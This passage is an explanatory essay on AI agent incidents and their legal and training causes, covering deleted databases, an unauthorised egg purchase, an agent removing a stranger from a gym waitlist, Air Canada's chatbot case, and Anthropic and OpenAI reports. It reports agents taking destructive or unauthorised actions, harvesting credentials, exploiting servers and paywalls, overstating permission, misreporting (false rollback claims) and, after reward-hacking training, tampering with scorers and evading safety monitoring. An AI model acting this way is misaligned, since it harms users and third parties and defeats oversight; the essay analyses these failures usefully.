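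These cases all come from users or companies with something at stake, and outsiders can check only parts of them. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, by contrast, the researchers could inspect the machines. Shapira and colleagues set up OpenClaw agents on isolated computers in February 2026, some running Claude Opus 4.6 and others Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public. The agents had email accounts and a chat server, and they could run any command. Twenty AI researchers talked to them over two weeks, and many tried to make them misbehave.

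In the clearest destructive case, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email, but it had no tool for doing so. She kept pressing, and it eventually offered a "nuclear" option, which was to reset its whole email setup. She approved, then approved again when the agent checked with her. The agent wiped its mail program, lost access to its mailbox and announced that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, where the owner found it. He wrote, "You broke my toy," and reinstalled everything by hand.

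The agent did ask twice, but it asked someone with no authority over the owner's computer. It also destroyed something useful and failed to do the one thing she had wanted.

The same agent also made a less obvious change to its owner's machine. When a researcher asked it to watch a file for changes, it started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.

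The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers were looking for failures and gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's own security advice recommends. They also noticed that the agents, when left alone, rarely took the initiative and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act by themselves.

### Sentences and locks

In the cases from real use, the safeguard was sometimes an instruction that the model read and sometimes a limit that software enforces regardless of what the model writes.

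| Case | Sentence in the model's text | Lock in the software | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Code freeze, repeated in capitals | None that could enforce the freeze | The database |
| Yue's inbox | Wait for approval | None that held back the deletions | Unclear, but probably recoverable from the trash |
| PocketOS | Rules against destructive commands | None on Railway's API | All the data, from Railway's disaster backups |
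| Shumer's Mac | None reported | Sandbox, which he had turned off | Unclear |
| Amazon's Kiro | Unknown | Request for authorisation, which the employee's permissions bypassed | The service, after 13 hours by the Financial Times account |

Lemkin and Yue had each asked the model to check with them first, and they mistook that request for a confirmation step. A real confirmation step would have blocked every action until they answered, even if the model had forgotten or ignored the request. Yue's harness executed each command as it arrived, and the only effective way to stop it was at the computer.

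Instructions such as "don't delete anything" can still be useful. Cases where an agent obeys them don't make the news, and Yue's instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But that inbox was probably too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not have revealed the fault she later blamed. She called trusting that result a "rookie mistake", though many careful people would have done the same.

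PocketOS also had written rules, and Crane concluded that such rules are advisory and that enforcement has to be built into the systems the agent connects to. He also quoted documentation in which Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but they did not stop this command. Railway had protections too, but only on its website, and the agent used a route that lacked them.

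How well access controls protect data also depends on who holds the permissions. Kiro inherited its operator's permissions, and Shumer had given his agent full access to his computer. Those permissions made sense for a person, who can usually tell a temporary folder from a lifetime of files. An agent with the same permissions can do as much damage as its owner could, before the owner has read the first command.

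Whether a deletion is irreversible depends less on the command than on whether copies exist, which the user may not know. Crane thought for more than a day that three months of records were gone, but Railway had a copy all along. That same month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for any restore point from before the evening of 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Crane's story spread widely online around that time, and it is hard to know how much the publicity helped him.

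Railway's disaster backups do not cover everything either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database but left the storage volume in place asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The loss would have looked much the same to both customers, but the reply was that the situations were very different, because Railway keeps snapshots for deletions of the volume itself.

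Recovery also comes too late to prevent some of the harm. On Saturday morning, the rental firms' staff had customers at the counter and could not see their bookings, and they did not get the database back until a later day.

### What a confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with a list of its failings, including "I guessed instead of verifying" and "I violated every principle I was given". Crane published the reply as a written confession, which was much of the reason the story spread. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted to score itself, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. The OpenClaw agent told Yue that she was right to be upset.

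These statements are weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, even though they sound like admissions of guilt. A model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation contains the rules, the deletion and an angry user asking why, so a remorseful list of broken rules fits well, whatever caused the deletion. The model has no separate record of its motives. At most it has the text of the session, including any reasoning it wrote before acting.

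Replit's agent said in the same episode that it had panicked and that rollback was impossible. Lemkin could check the claim about rollback, and it was false. There is no reason to put more trust in the agent's claim that it panicked, which nobody can verify.

The PocketOS confession mixes facts people can verify with claims they can't. The request to Railway is on record, and Crane confirmed that the rules the agent quoted matched its instructions. But the agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That may be true, but the agent could equally have written it without ever having produced any reasoning about the scope of the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat such details skeptically, since the chatbot had supplied some of them itself.

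One of the rules the agent confessed to breaking forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code. The agent had not used git to delete the volume, so read literally, the rule was not broken. Whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted the agent to stop, but the agent did not distinguish between the rule's wording and its intent in its confession.

Logs are better evidence. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac, and the user gave Claude the log. Willison (2025) quoted the reply, which identified a command to delete three project folders and then "~/", the shorthand for the home folder. This was again a model explaining a model's mistake, but anyone who knows the notation can see from the command that the explanation is correct. The log shows what a safeguard would have needed to catch, though not why the model added those two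 characters.

A model's promises deserve the same caution as its explanations. The OpenClaw agent told Yue, "It won't happen again," and wrote that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval first. Writing an apology does not retrain the model. The saved rule could influence later sessions, and it is less likely to disappear in compaction because it is in a file rather than a chat. But OpenClaw agents can edit their own memory files, and the new rule sets the same requirement as the instruction that had already failed.

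## Who is bound when an assistant buys, books or promises something?

When an assistant spends a user's money, whether the user can get it back depends on the seller, the card company and the law, and much of the law assumes that a person placed the order.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed to log in to grocery services to compare prices, so Fowler gave it access to his accounts. Without thinking about it, he also gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

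According to Fowler's column, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it moved on to the delivery service Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and four fees brought the total to $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68.

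A confirmation step should have prevented this. OpenAI's launch announcement, as Futurism quoted it, said Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

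"Occasionally" suggests that Fowler was not the only user Operator failed to ask for confirmation, and that the step depended at least partly on the model identifying the action as a purchase. If so, the safeguard was similar to Lemkin's code freeze, in that nothing would block the checkout if the model failed to ask. OpenAI has since said that ChatGPT will ask permission before making a purchase, according to AARP.

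In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user named Fowler asked the AI assistant Operator to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought some without his authorisation. This was overreach. Specification gaming explains it poorly, because the purchase met neither the wording of his request nor its purpose. He had asked only for a search, and the eggs cost more than twice as much as others Operator had already found.

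### A stranger on the waiting list

Fowler lost only his own money. In August 2026 an Australian man's assistant took something from a stranger.

The man, whom Australia's ABC News called Andrew, asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, the agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not properly check who was allowed to cancel a place, and the agent used this flaw to remove another customer from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

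When Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't. It had said it "tested" the removal, but it had done so on a real gym's list, and the other customer had lost their place. Andrew later had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

The day after the ABC's report, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued a notice connecting the incident to specification gaming (ASD, 2026). The label fits better here than it does for the eggs, because Andrew asked to move up and he did. But a receptionist would have told him that the only fair way to move up a queue is to wait for someone ahead to leave. The agent made someone leave, which Andrew had not approved, so this was also overreach.

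The story depends heavily on Andrew's own account, and ASD's notice repeats the ABC's report without adding evidence. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that any similar software could do this, but that the leading labs' latest models would usually refuse. Published reports identify the agent's model only as Claude.

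### Air Canada's chatbot

An assistant can also commit its owner to something by what it writes. If a shop's assistant emails a customer, "We will refund the full price by Friday," the owner may have to honor that promise even though nobody approved it. Air Canada unsuccessfully argued a version of the claim that such a promise doesn't count.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Before booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid full price and applied within a week. An employee eventually admitted that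 the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this argument "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

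Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that the company owe the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly give false or misleading information, that the customer reasonably rely on that information, and that the customer lose something as a result. Moffatt met the last two conditions by buying last-minute tickets that they would not have bought at full price.

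This is narrower than a rule that companies must keep every promise their chatbots make. The shop's customer had already paid for the parcel when the email about a refund arrived. Unless the email changed what she did, she lost nothing by believing it, and Moffatt's argument would not help her much. She might have a different claim, for example if she had agreed to drop her complaint in return for the refund, or if consumer law entitled her to a refund anyway. But the owner would be unwise to rely on the defence that the assistant wrote the email.

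The decision also has limited authority. Business Law Today noted that it does not come from a court, and the law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also argued its case badly, relying on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. A better-prepared company with a prominent warning beside its chatbot might do better.

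Blaming the chatbot would hardly work better. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that US law does not allow anyone to hold an AI agent itself legally responsible, so someone else has to pay.

### A policy nobody had made

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, the coding tool that later deleted PocketOS's database, were being logged out when they switched computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" cited a policy that did not exist, replying that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

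The customer posted the reply online, and other programmers took it as an official announcement. Many of them use several computers for work, and some said they were cancelling. A Cursor representative corrected the statement on Reddit three hours later, dev.ua reported. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell then apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

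A customer had something to claim from Air Canada because its chatbot had invented a benefit. Cursor's customers had no promise to enforce, since its support bot, Sam, had invented a restriction, and the company lost subscriptions instead. Although Sam had only answered an email, a support reply can have the effect of a company announcement if customers have no reason to doubt it.

### When a person buys from a machine

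The main American rules on automated sales were written long before language models. They are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Its term "electronic agent" covers any program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does, including a simple online checkout as well as a modern assistant. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A buyer therefore can't get out of a purchase just by showing that nobody reviewed it.

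Section 10 lets individuals avoid the effects of a mistake in limited circumstances. The Arizona Legislature's version, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, applies when a person makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.

Suppose Fowler had done his own shopping and typed 11 cartons instead of 1, and the store's software had charged him immediately. He could cancel the order if he promptly reported the error, followed the store's reasonable instructions for returning the eggs and had not eaten any. The store could not take this right away in its terms and conditions. But if it had shown him "11 cartons" and asked him to confirm, he could not cancel under section 10, though he could still try the general law on mistakes in contracts. The rule gives sellers a good reason to add a confirmation step.

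It does very little for the person whose own assistant makes the mistake. Fowler made no error in dealing with Instacart, because Operator dealt with Instacart for him. If the checkout offered a chance to review the order, that chance went to Operator, which had made the mistake. Fowler also made no error in dealing with Operator, because he had asked for what he wanted. A lawyer who argued that Operator was OpenAI's electronic agent would therefore still have no error of Fowler's to correct.

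The remaining question is whether the order was Fowler's. The act attributes an order to a person if it resulted from something that person did, which clearly covers a business that programs a computer to reorder stock when supplies run low. It less clearly covers someone who told a program only to look. But Instacart received an order from Fowler's account, with his card and address, and had no obvious way of knowing what he had told Operator.

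### The European order button

Article 8 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as the Consumer Rights Directive, requires online sellers to make sure consumers explicitly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay. If consumers order by pressing a button, its label must be "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer. ECC Netherlands' *Order button on e-commerce website must clearly convey obligation to pay* (2022) gives "Buy now" as another acceptable label.

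In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that only the words on a button, not the rest of the page, determine whether it is clear enough. The case concerned a German who had reserved hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button whose label meant "complete booking". He didn't turn up, and the hotel wanted a cancellation fee. In *VT, UR v Conny GmbH* (2024), the court applied the rule to a service that charged tenants only if it recovered rent for them, and held that a button needs the warning even when the customer may never have to pay.

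Suppose a woman in Lyon asks her assistant to find a hotel, and the assistant books one. If the button was labelled only "Continue", she has a strong argument that the booking does not bind her, regardless of who or what pressed it. If it was labelled "Order with obligation to pay", the hotel has met the directive's labelling requirement, but she has not seen the warning. The hotel could argue that she acknowledged the obligation through a tool she chose to use. She could argue that the rule exists to make a person stop and think, and that software pressing a button is not an explicit acknowledgement by her. The directive's wording does not clearly settle which argument is right.

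A clearer label may not do much to stop the assistant, either. The rule makes sense for people, who skim a page and then look at the button. A model may process the whole page, including the price, and still go ahead because it has misunderstood what the user wants.

EU consumers have a second protection that may be more useful here. They can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they could return a jacket that an assistant had bought by mistake. But the right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so it would not have covered Fowler's eggs and would not help the woman in Lyon.

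### Authorised, delivered and wrong

In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that this safeguard won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs approval for everything only speeds up checkout. Shoppers may disagree, since Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reported that many remained wary of letting agents make the final decision, even as the card companies competed to build systems for it.

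Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, gives the example of an agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. The user authorised the spending and the merchants supplied what the agent ordered, but the family can't use the holiday.

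Card disputes are a poor way to resolve an agent's bad purchase. OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve the usual card protections, according to Wagman, but those protections don't clearly decide who pays for an agent's bad judgement. Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In the United States, for example, credit card holders can dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, but the airline would point out that it sold the family the flights their agent had chosen.

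Payment companies are trying to produce better evidence of what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's request and approval in a "mandate", a digital document with a cryptographic signature that makes later changes detectable. Mastercard has a system called Agent Pay. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told Umoh in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that it is important to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. He also wants a person to be able to say no.

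A mandate might well have saved Fowler his $31. He had given no permission to buy anything, so a payment system that required a signed mandate could have refused the charge. A mandate would do less for the family, because "a beach holiday for under $5,000" is a valid mandate, and a booking for the wrong weekend would satisfy it unless it specified the dates. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and conditions, such as never buying anything nonrefundable without asking. That would help, but people often realize what their conditions are only when they see what they are about to buy.

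### Who should take the loss?

Wagman writes in an opinion article that no rule currently determines whether the user, developer, merchant or payment company is responsible when an agent stays within its spending limit but gets the purchase wrong. This is one expert's view, and existing contract and card rules will settle some disputes. But there is no agreement on who should be responsible.

The user is the obvious person to hold responsible, because they chose the assistant, wrote the instruction and supplied the card. If anyone could undo a purchase by blaming the assistant, some people would do so whenever they changed their minds, and honest merchants would lose money. This argument is strong when the instruction was vague, but much weaker for Fowler, who clearly asked for a search and was using a product whose maker had said it should ask before buying.

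At a banking conference in November 2026, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. OpenAI could fix Operator's missing confirmations for every customer, while Fowler could not inspect how the confirmation step worked. A company that had to refund purchases that exceeded a customer's instructions would also have a reason to build a confirmation step the model could not skip.

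Proving that the software exceeded its instructions is easy for the eggs but hard for a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It can also be hard to identify the provider. Andrew, for example, was running free software from one developer with a model from another, and he could change the settings himself.

Sometimes the business dealing with the agent could have prevented the harm most easily. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the agent had found an existing weakness in the gym's software faster than a person would. A simple check on who was cancelling would have protected the stranger from Andrew's agent and from any member willing to do the same thing by hand. Instacart's position is different because it received what looked like an ordinary order.

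Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by placing it on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chip cards, making the party that had not adopted the technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. By that test, OpenAI should pay for the eggs, and the gym's software supplier should bear much of the blame for the waiting list. Who should bear the loss for the wrong weekend would depend on whether the user had given the dates. This approach seems sensible, but the companies now writing the technical standards have little reason to adopt it because, as Wagman points out, each would prefer the loss to fall on somebody else.

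Rules about money also leave out people who were never part of the purchase. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list had no agreement with Andrew or the makers of his assistant, and may not have known why the place was gone. A refund would not help someone who only wanted to get into the class. The gym might have been able to restore the place by hand, but only if someone told it what had happened.

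## Why does an assistant act when it should ask?

After Operator bought eggs without asking, OpenAI said it was examining why the agent sometimes skipped the confirmation. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published analyses of other failures, using logs and experiments unavailable to outsiders. The analyses point to several causes. One of them, the way developers score models in training, may make some of the others more likely.

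### A score that favours finishing

Developers train models for agent work partly by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the boat program. Software scores each attempt at a practice task, and it can often check whether the model finished. It is harder to score whether the model should have asked first, because that depends on what a particular user would have wanted.

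Suppose a developer trains an assistant on practice customer complaints. In one, the shop owes a customer $80, but the refund tool rejects anything above $50 unless a manager approves it. The assistant can ask the manager, or it can send two refunds of $40.

The numbers in this example are invented. The scoring software gives 1 point for finishing the refund and 0.3 for asking, since asking is sensible but leaves the customer waiting. Splitting the refund works 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of attempts, a check detects the split and deducts 2 points, whether or not the money went out. Splitting therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.7 points, more than twice what asking earns, so over many attempts training pushes the model towards splitting refunds, even if the model never calculates these averages.

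Changing one number at a time shows how far the developer would have to go to make asking the better choice.

| Invented number | In the example | Asking scores higher when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Points for asking | 0.3 | above 0.7 |
| Share of workarounds that a check catches | 5 percent | above 25 percent |
| Points deducted when a check catches one | 2 | above 10 |
| Share of workarounds that succeed | 80 percent | below 40 percent |

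The success rate rises as models improve, which is a problem for developers because scoring that trained an older model to ask could train its successor to act. If 95 percent of a more capable model's workarounds succeed, for example, acting is worth 0.85 points under the same scoring.

Increasing the reward for asking can also go wrong. If asking always earned 0.8 points, the model would do best to ask whenever it had less than an 80 percent chance of finishing by itself, even for a $10 refund that needs no approval. It might work better to have a simulated manager answer the model's questions. If the model then finished 90 percent of the refunds and lost 0.1 points for the delay, asking would be worth 0.8 points, which is more than the workaround would earn even without any extra penalty.

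The example also leaves out the reason for the $50 limit, which might be to prevent fraud. If one split refund in ten went to a fraudster and each of those cost the shop the equivalent of 6 points, counting that loss would lower the workaround's score to 0.1. But the scoring software would count it only if the developer had built it to.

Real training involves many tasks, and outsiders can't inspect most of the scores, so the example shows only how such a bias could arise. Developers also train models to ask. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to follow rules about when to get a user's confirmation, and developers who build on the model can adjust some of them. But OpenAI also treats needless asking as a fault. One test in the card covers agents that ask for permission when the task is clear and nothing requires them to wait, which OpenAI classes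 as "task avoidance". The test measures whether a monitor can spot this behaviour and is not a training score, but it shows that developers are trying to avoid both asking too little and asking too much.

The same card describes a change in how OpenAI prevents agents from overwriting a user's work. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them, while also "improving autonomy". GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at avoiding overwrites, and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. The test covers only one kind of damage.

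### Whatever nobody has forbidden

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI studied how its own staff used the model as a coding agent. It attributes much of the misbehaviour it found to the model's eagerness to finish, combined with a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless someone has "explicitly and unambiguously" prohibited it.

In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server), which the card calls 1, 2 and 3. The model looked for those names in one place and could not find them. Instead of asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that machine 6 might have held work not yet saved to the project's history. It stopped after the user objected.

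The user had never said to leave machines 5, 6 and 7 alone, and few people would think to. Someone who asks a removal firm to take away three numbered boxes doesn't also list the boxes to leave, and if the firm can't find the right ones, it calls the customer to ask.

In another case, a user had asked the model to keep a job running on a remote computer, but the job could not read its files. The model searched hidden folders on the local machine for saved login details, copied them to the remote computer and restarted the job. According to OpenAI, the user had not authorised it to find credentials or move them between machines. The PocketOS agent had taken a token without permission in much the same way three months before this model's release.

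Both accounts are summaries from OpenAI's monitoring software, so they are more reliable about what the model did than about why. In the virtual machine case, the model also made an ordinary mistake. It concluded that the right machines were missing, when they may have been listed somewhere else. But this mistake would have done no harm if the model had reported the machines missing and waited.

An agent sometimes has to treat silence as permission. A user who asks it to fix a bug does not separately authorise it to open each file, and an agent that needed explicit permission for every step would be useless. Longer lists of prohibitions can't solve the problem, because they still leave gaps. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the Philadelphia tip ruled out several kinds of action but did not mention forms. People mostly handle such gaps by considering who would object, and a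 request to delete three named machines leaves little doubt that the user would object to deleting others.

Some models have claimed permission that nobody gave. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The company says these actions were meant to complete the user's task, not to serve a goal of the model's own. That is somewhat reassuring about the model's aims, but a harness that relies on the model's account of what the user allowed has no protection against overstated permission.

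### Persistence

In the refund example, a person would be most likely to ask after the tool's rejection. Anthropic's October 2026 report, which disclosed the Philadelphia tip, describes several cases where Claude got around a similar restriction. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence".

Bot Mutiny describes three cases in detail. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool during a scientific analysis, it exploited a weakness in the university's server to run its own commands there. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to contact the server behind the map directly. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic says that in a milder group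 of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool.

Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, report what appears to be the same statistics project. The data was Georgia's total vote counts, which the state sells to the public. An Anthropic spokesperson said the model had requested the token "without being asked to" and had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records.

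The office of Georgia's secretary of state then said that the information was available on its free public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). If so, the state lost little or nothing, and "bypassed a paywall" makes the incident sound worse than it was. But the model did not use the Data Hub. If it had asked the researcher, the researcher might have pointed it to the free source, decided to pay, or said that the project could do without the data.

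Users often want an agent to keep trying after a failure. Much of a coding agent's productivity comes from trying something else when a test fails. But a technical fault and a deliberate restriction can look similar to an agent. A crashed server and a server that requires payment may both return a short message refusing the request. Trying another route is the right response to the crash, but a fee or a login exists because somebody chose to restrict access.

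Some training and testing may strengthen the habit of acting without asking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that cybersecurity exercises in particular favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. The company now asks its testing partners to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for another way to complete it, which may take them outside the exercise.

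Instructions from the user or developer can also make an assistant more likely to act without asking. OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach can be more pronounced when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, emphasises persistence. OpenAI also suspects that Sol oversteps more than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, where it works longest on each problem. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of prompts, and people may write such prompts mainly for long and difficult tasks, where more can go wrong anyway. Still, the effect is plausible and easy to avoid. Summer Yue had tried to remove every "be proactive" line from her agent's settings, and the operator of MJ Rathbun had repeatedly told that agent not to ask.

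### Explaining away the evidence

An agent with good reason to stop may still talk itself into continuing. The best evidence comes from four incidents in which Claude models, while being tested on their hacking ability, broke into real organisations' systems.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after the company reviewed about 141,000 test runs. The company found the fourth in August.

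In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, whose database the model then entered. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was fake, partly because it did not recognise some genuine security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

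Anthropic at first largely accepted that the model had been mistaken, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment. In September it withdrew part of this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

The change followed experiments in which the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to copies of the model that had not been working on the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

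Honest mistakes should have become less common as the evidence improved, so these results count heavily against that explanation. They fit better with what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. Anthropic calls the other problem recklessness, which means continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether the setting was real or simulated, which was true but irrelevant if real people could be hurt.

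Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its error, but when the researchers reran the later part of the test, it usually continued the attack.

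In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not reach its target and repeatedly tried to abandon the task. It had no way to end the run, and went on to break into other organisations' systems. According to SecurityWeek, 87 percent of its reasoning treated those systems as part of the exercise, and 1 percent raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the others, mainly because the model had tried to stop. Its attempts also suggest a simple improvement, which is to build harnesses that let a model end the run.

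A false statement in the prompt contributed to all four incidents, and it is fair to blame Anthropic and its testing partner for that. But the false statement can't fully explain what Mythos 5 does. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

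These were hacking tests, and the models ran without the cyberattack filters that Anthropic uses in its public products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. In a simulated version of one of the exercises, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5. But an office assistant could make the same kind of error on a smaller scale if it saw a sign that a database was live, or that a message would reach a real customer, and found a reason to treat the situation as a test.

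### Training a model to cheat

All this still leaves open whether training on faulty scores can make a model more willing to cause harm. Anthropic tested this directly.

The company had reason to suspect its own training. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes in its code addressed to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had apparently carried the habit over from training tasks that did have a reviewer. It was also adding many caveats to its answers to exploit a score meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to check them, and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems ranging from exploitable scores to broken tasks. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings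 as false alarms.

Anthropic took a model of the same class as its Opus models and trained it on 80 real training tasks whose scoring could be exploited. Models had already exploited some of these tasks in training, and reviewers had found the flaws in the others. The researchers then put the trained model in simulated situations. Some drew on the UK institute's test and on an incident in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another language model made up the result of every tool call, so the model being tested could not affect any real system.

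The model trained on exploitable tasks broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and other organisations. It would tamper with the software that scored it, and would give advice on making biological weapons if a grader would reward that. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models were run through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

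The before-and-after comparison is the most useful part because the two versions differed only in the extra training. It supports Anthropic's conclusion that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take a long series of harmful actions to complete a task. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes similar evidence from an earlier Anthropic paper, in which a model trained on real coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

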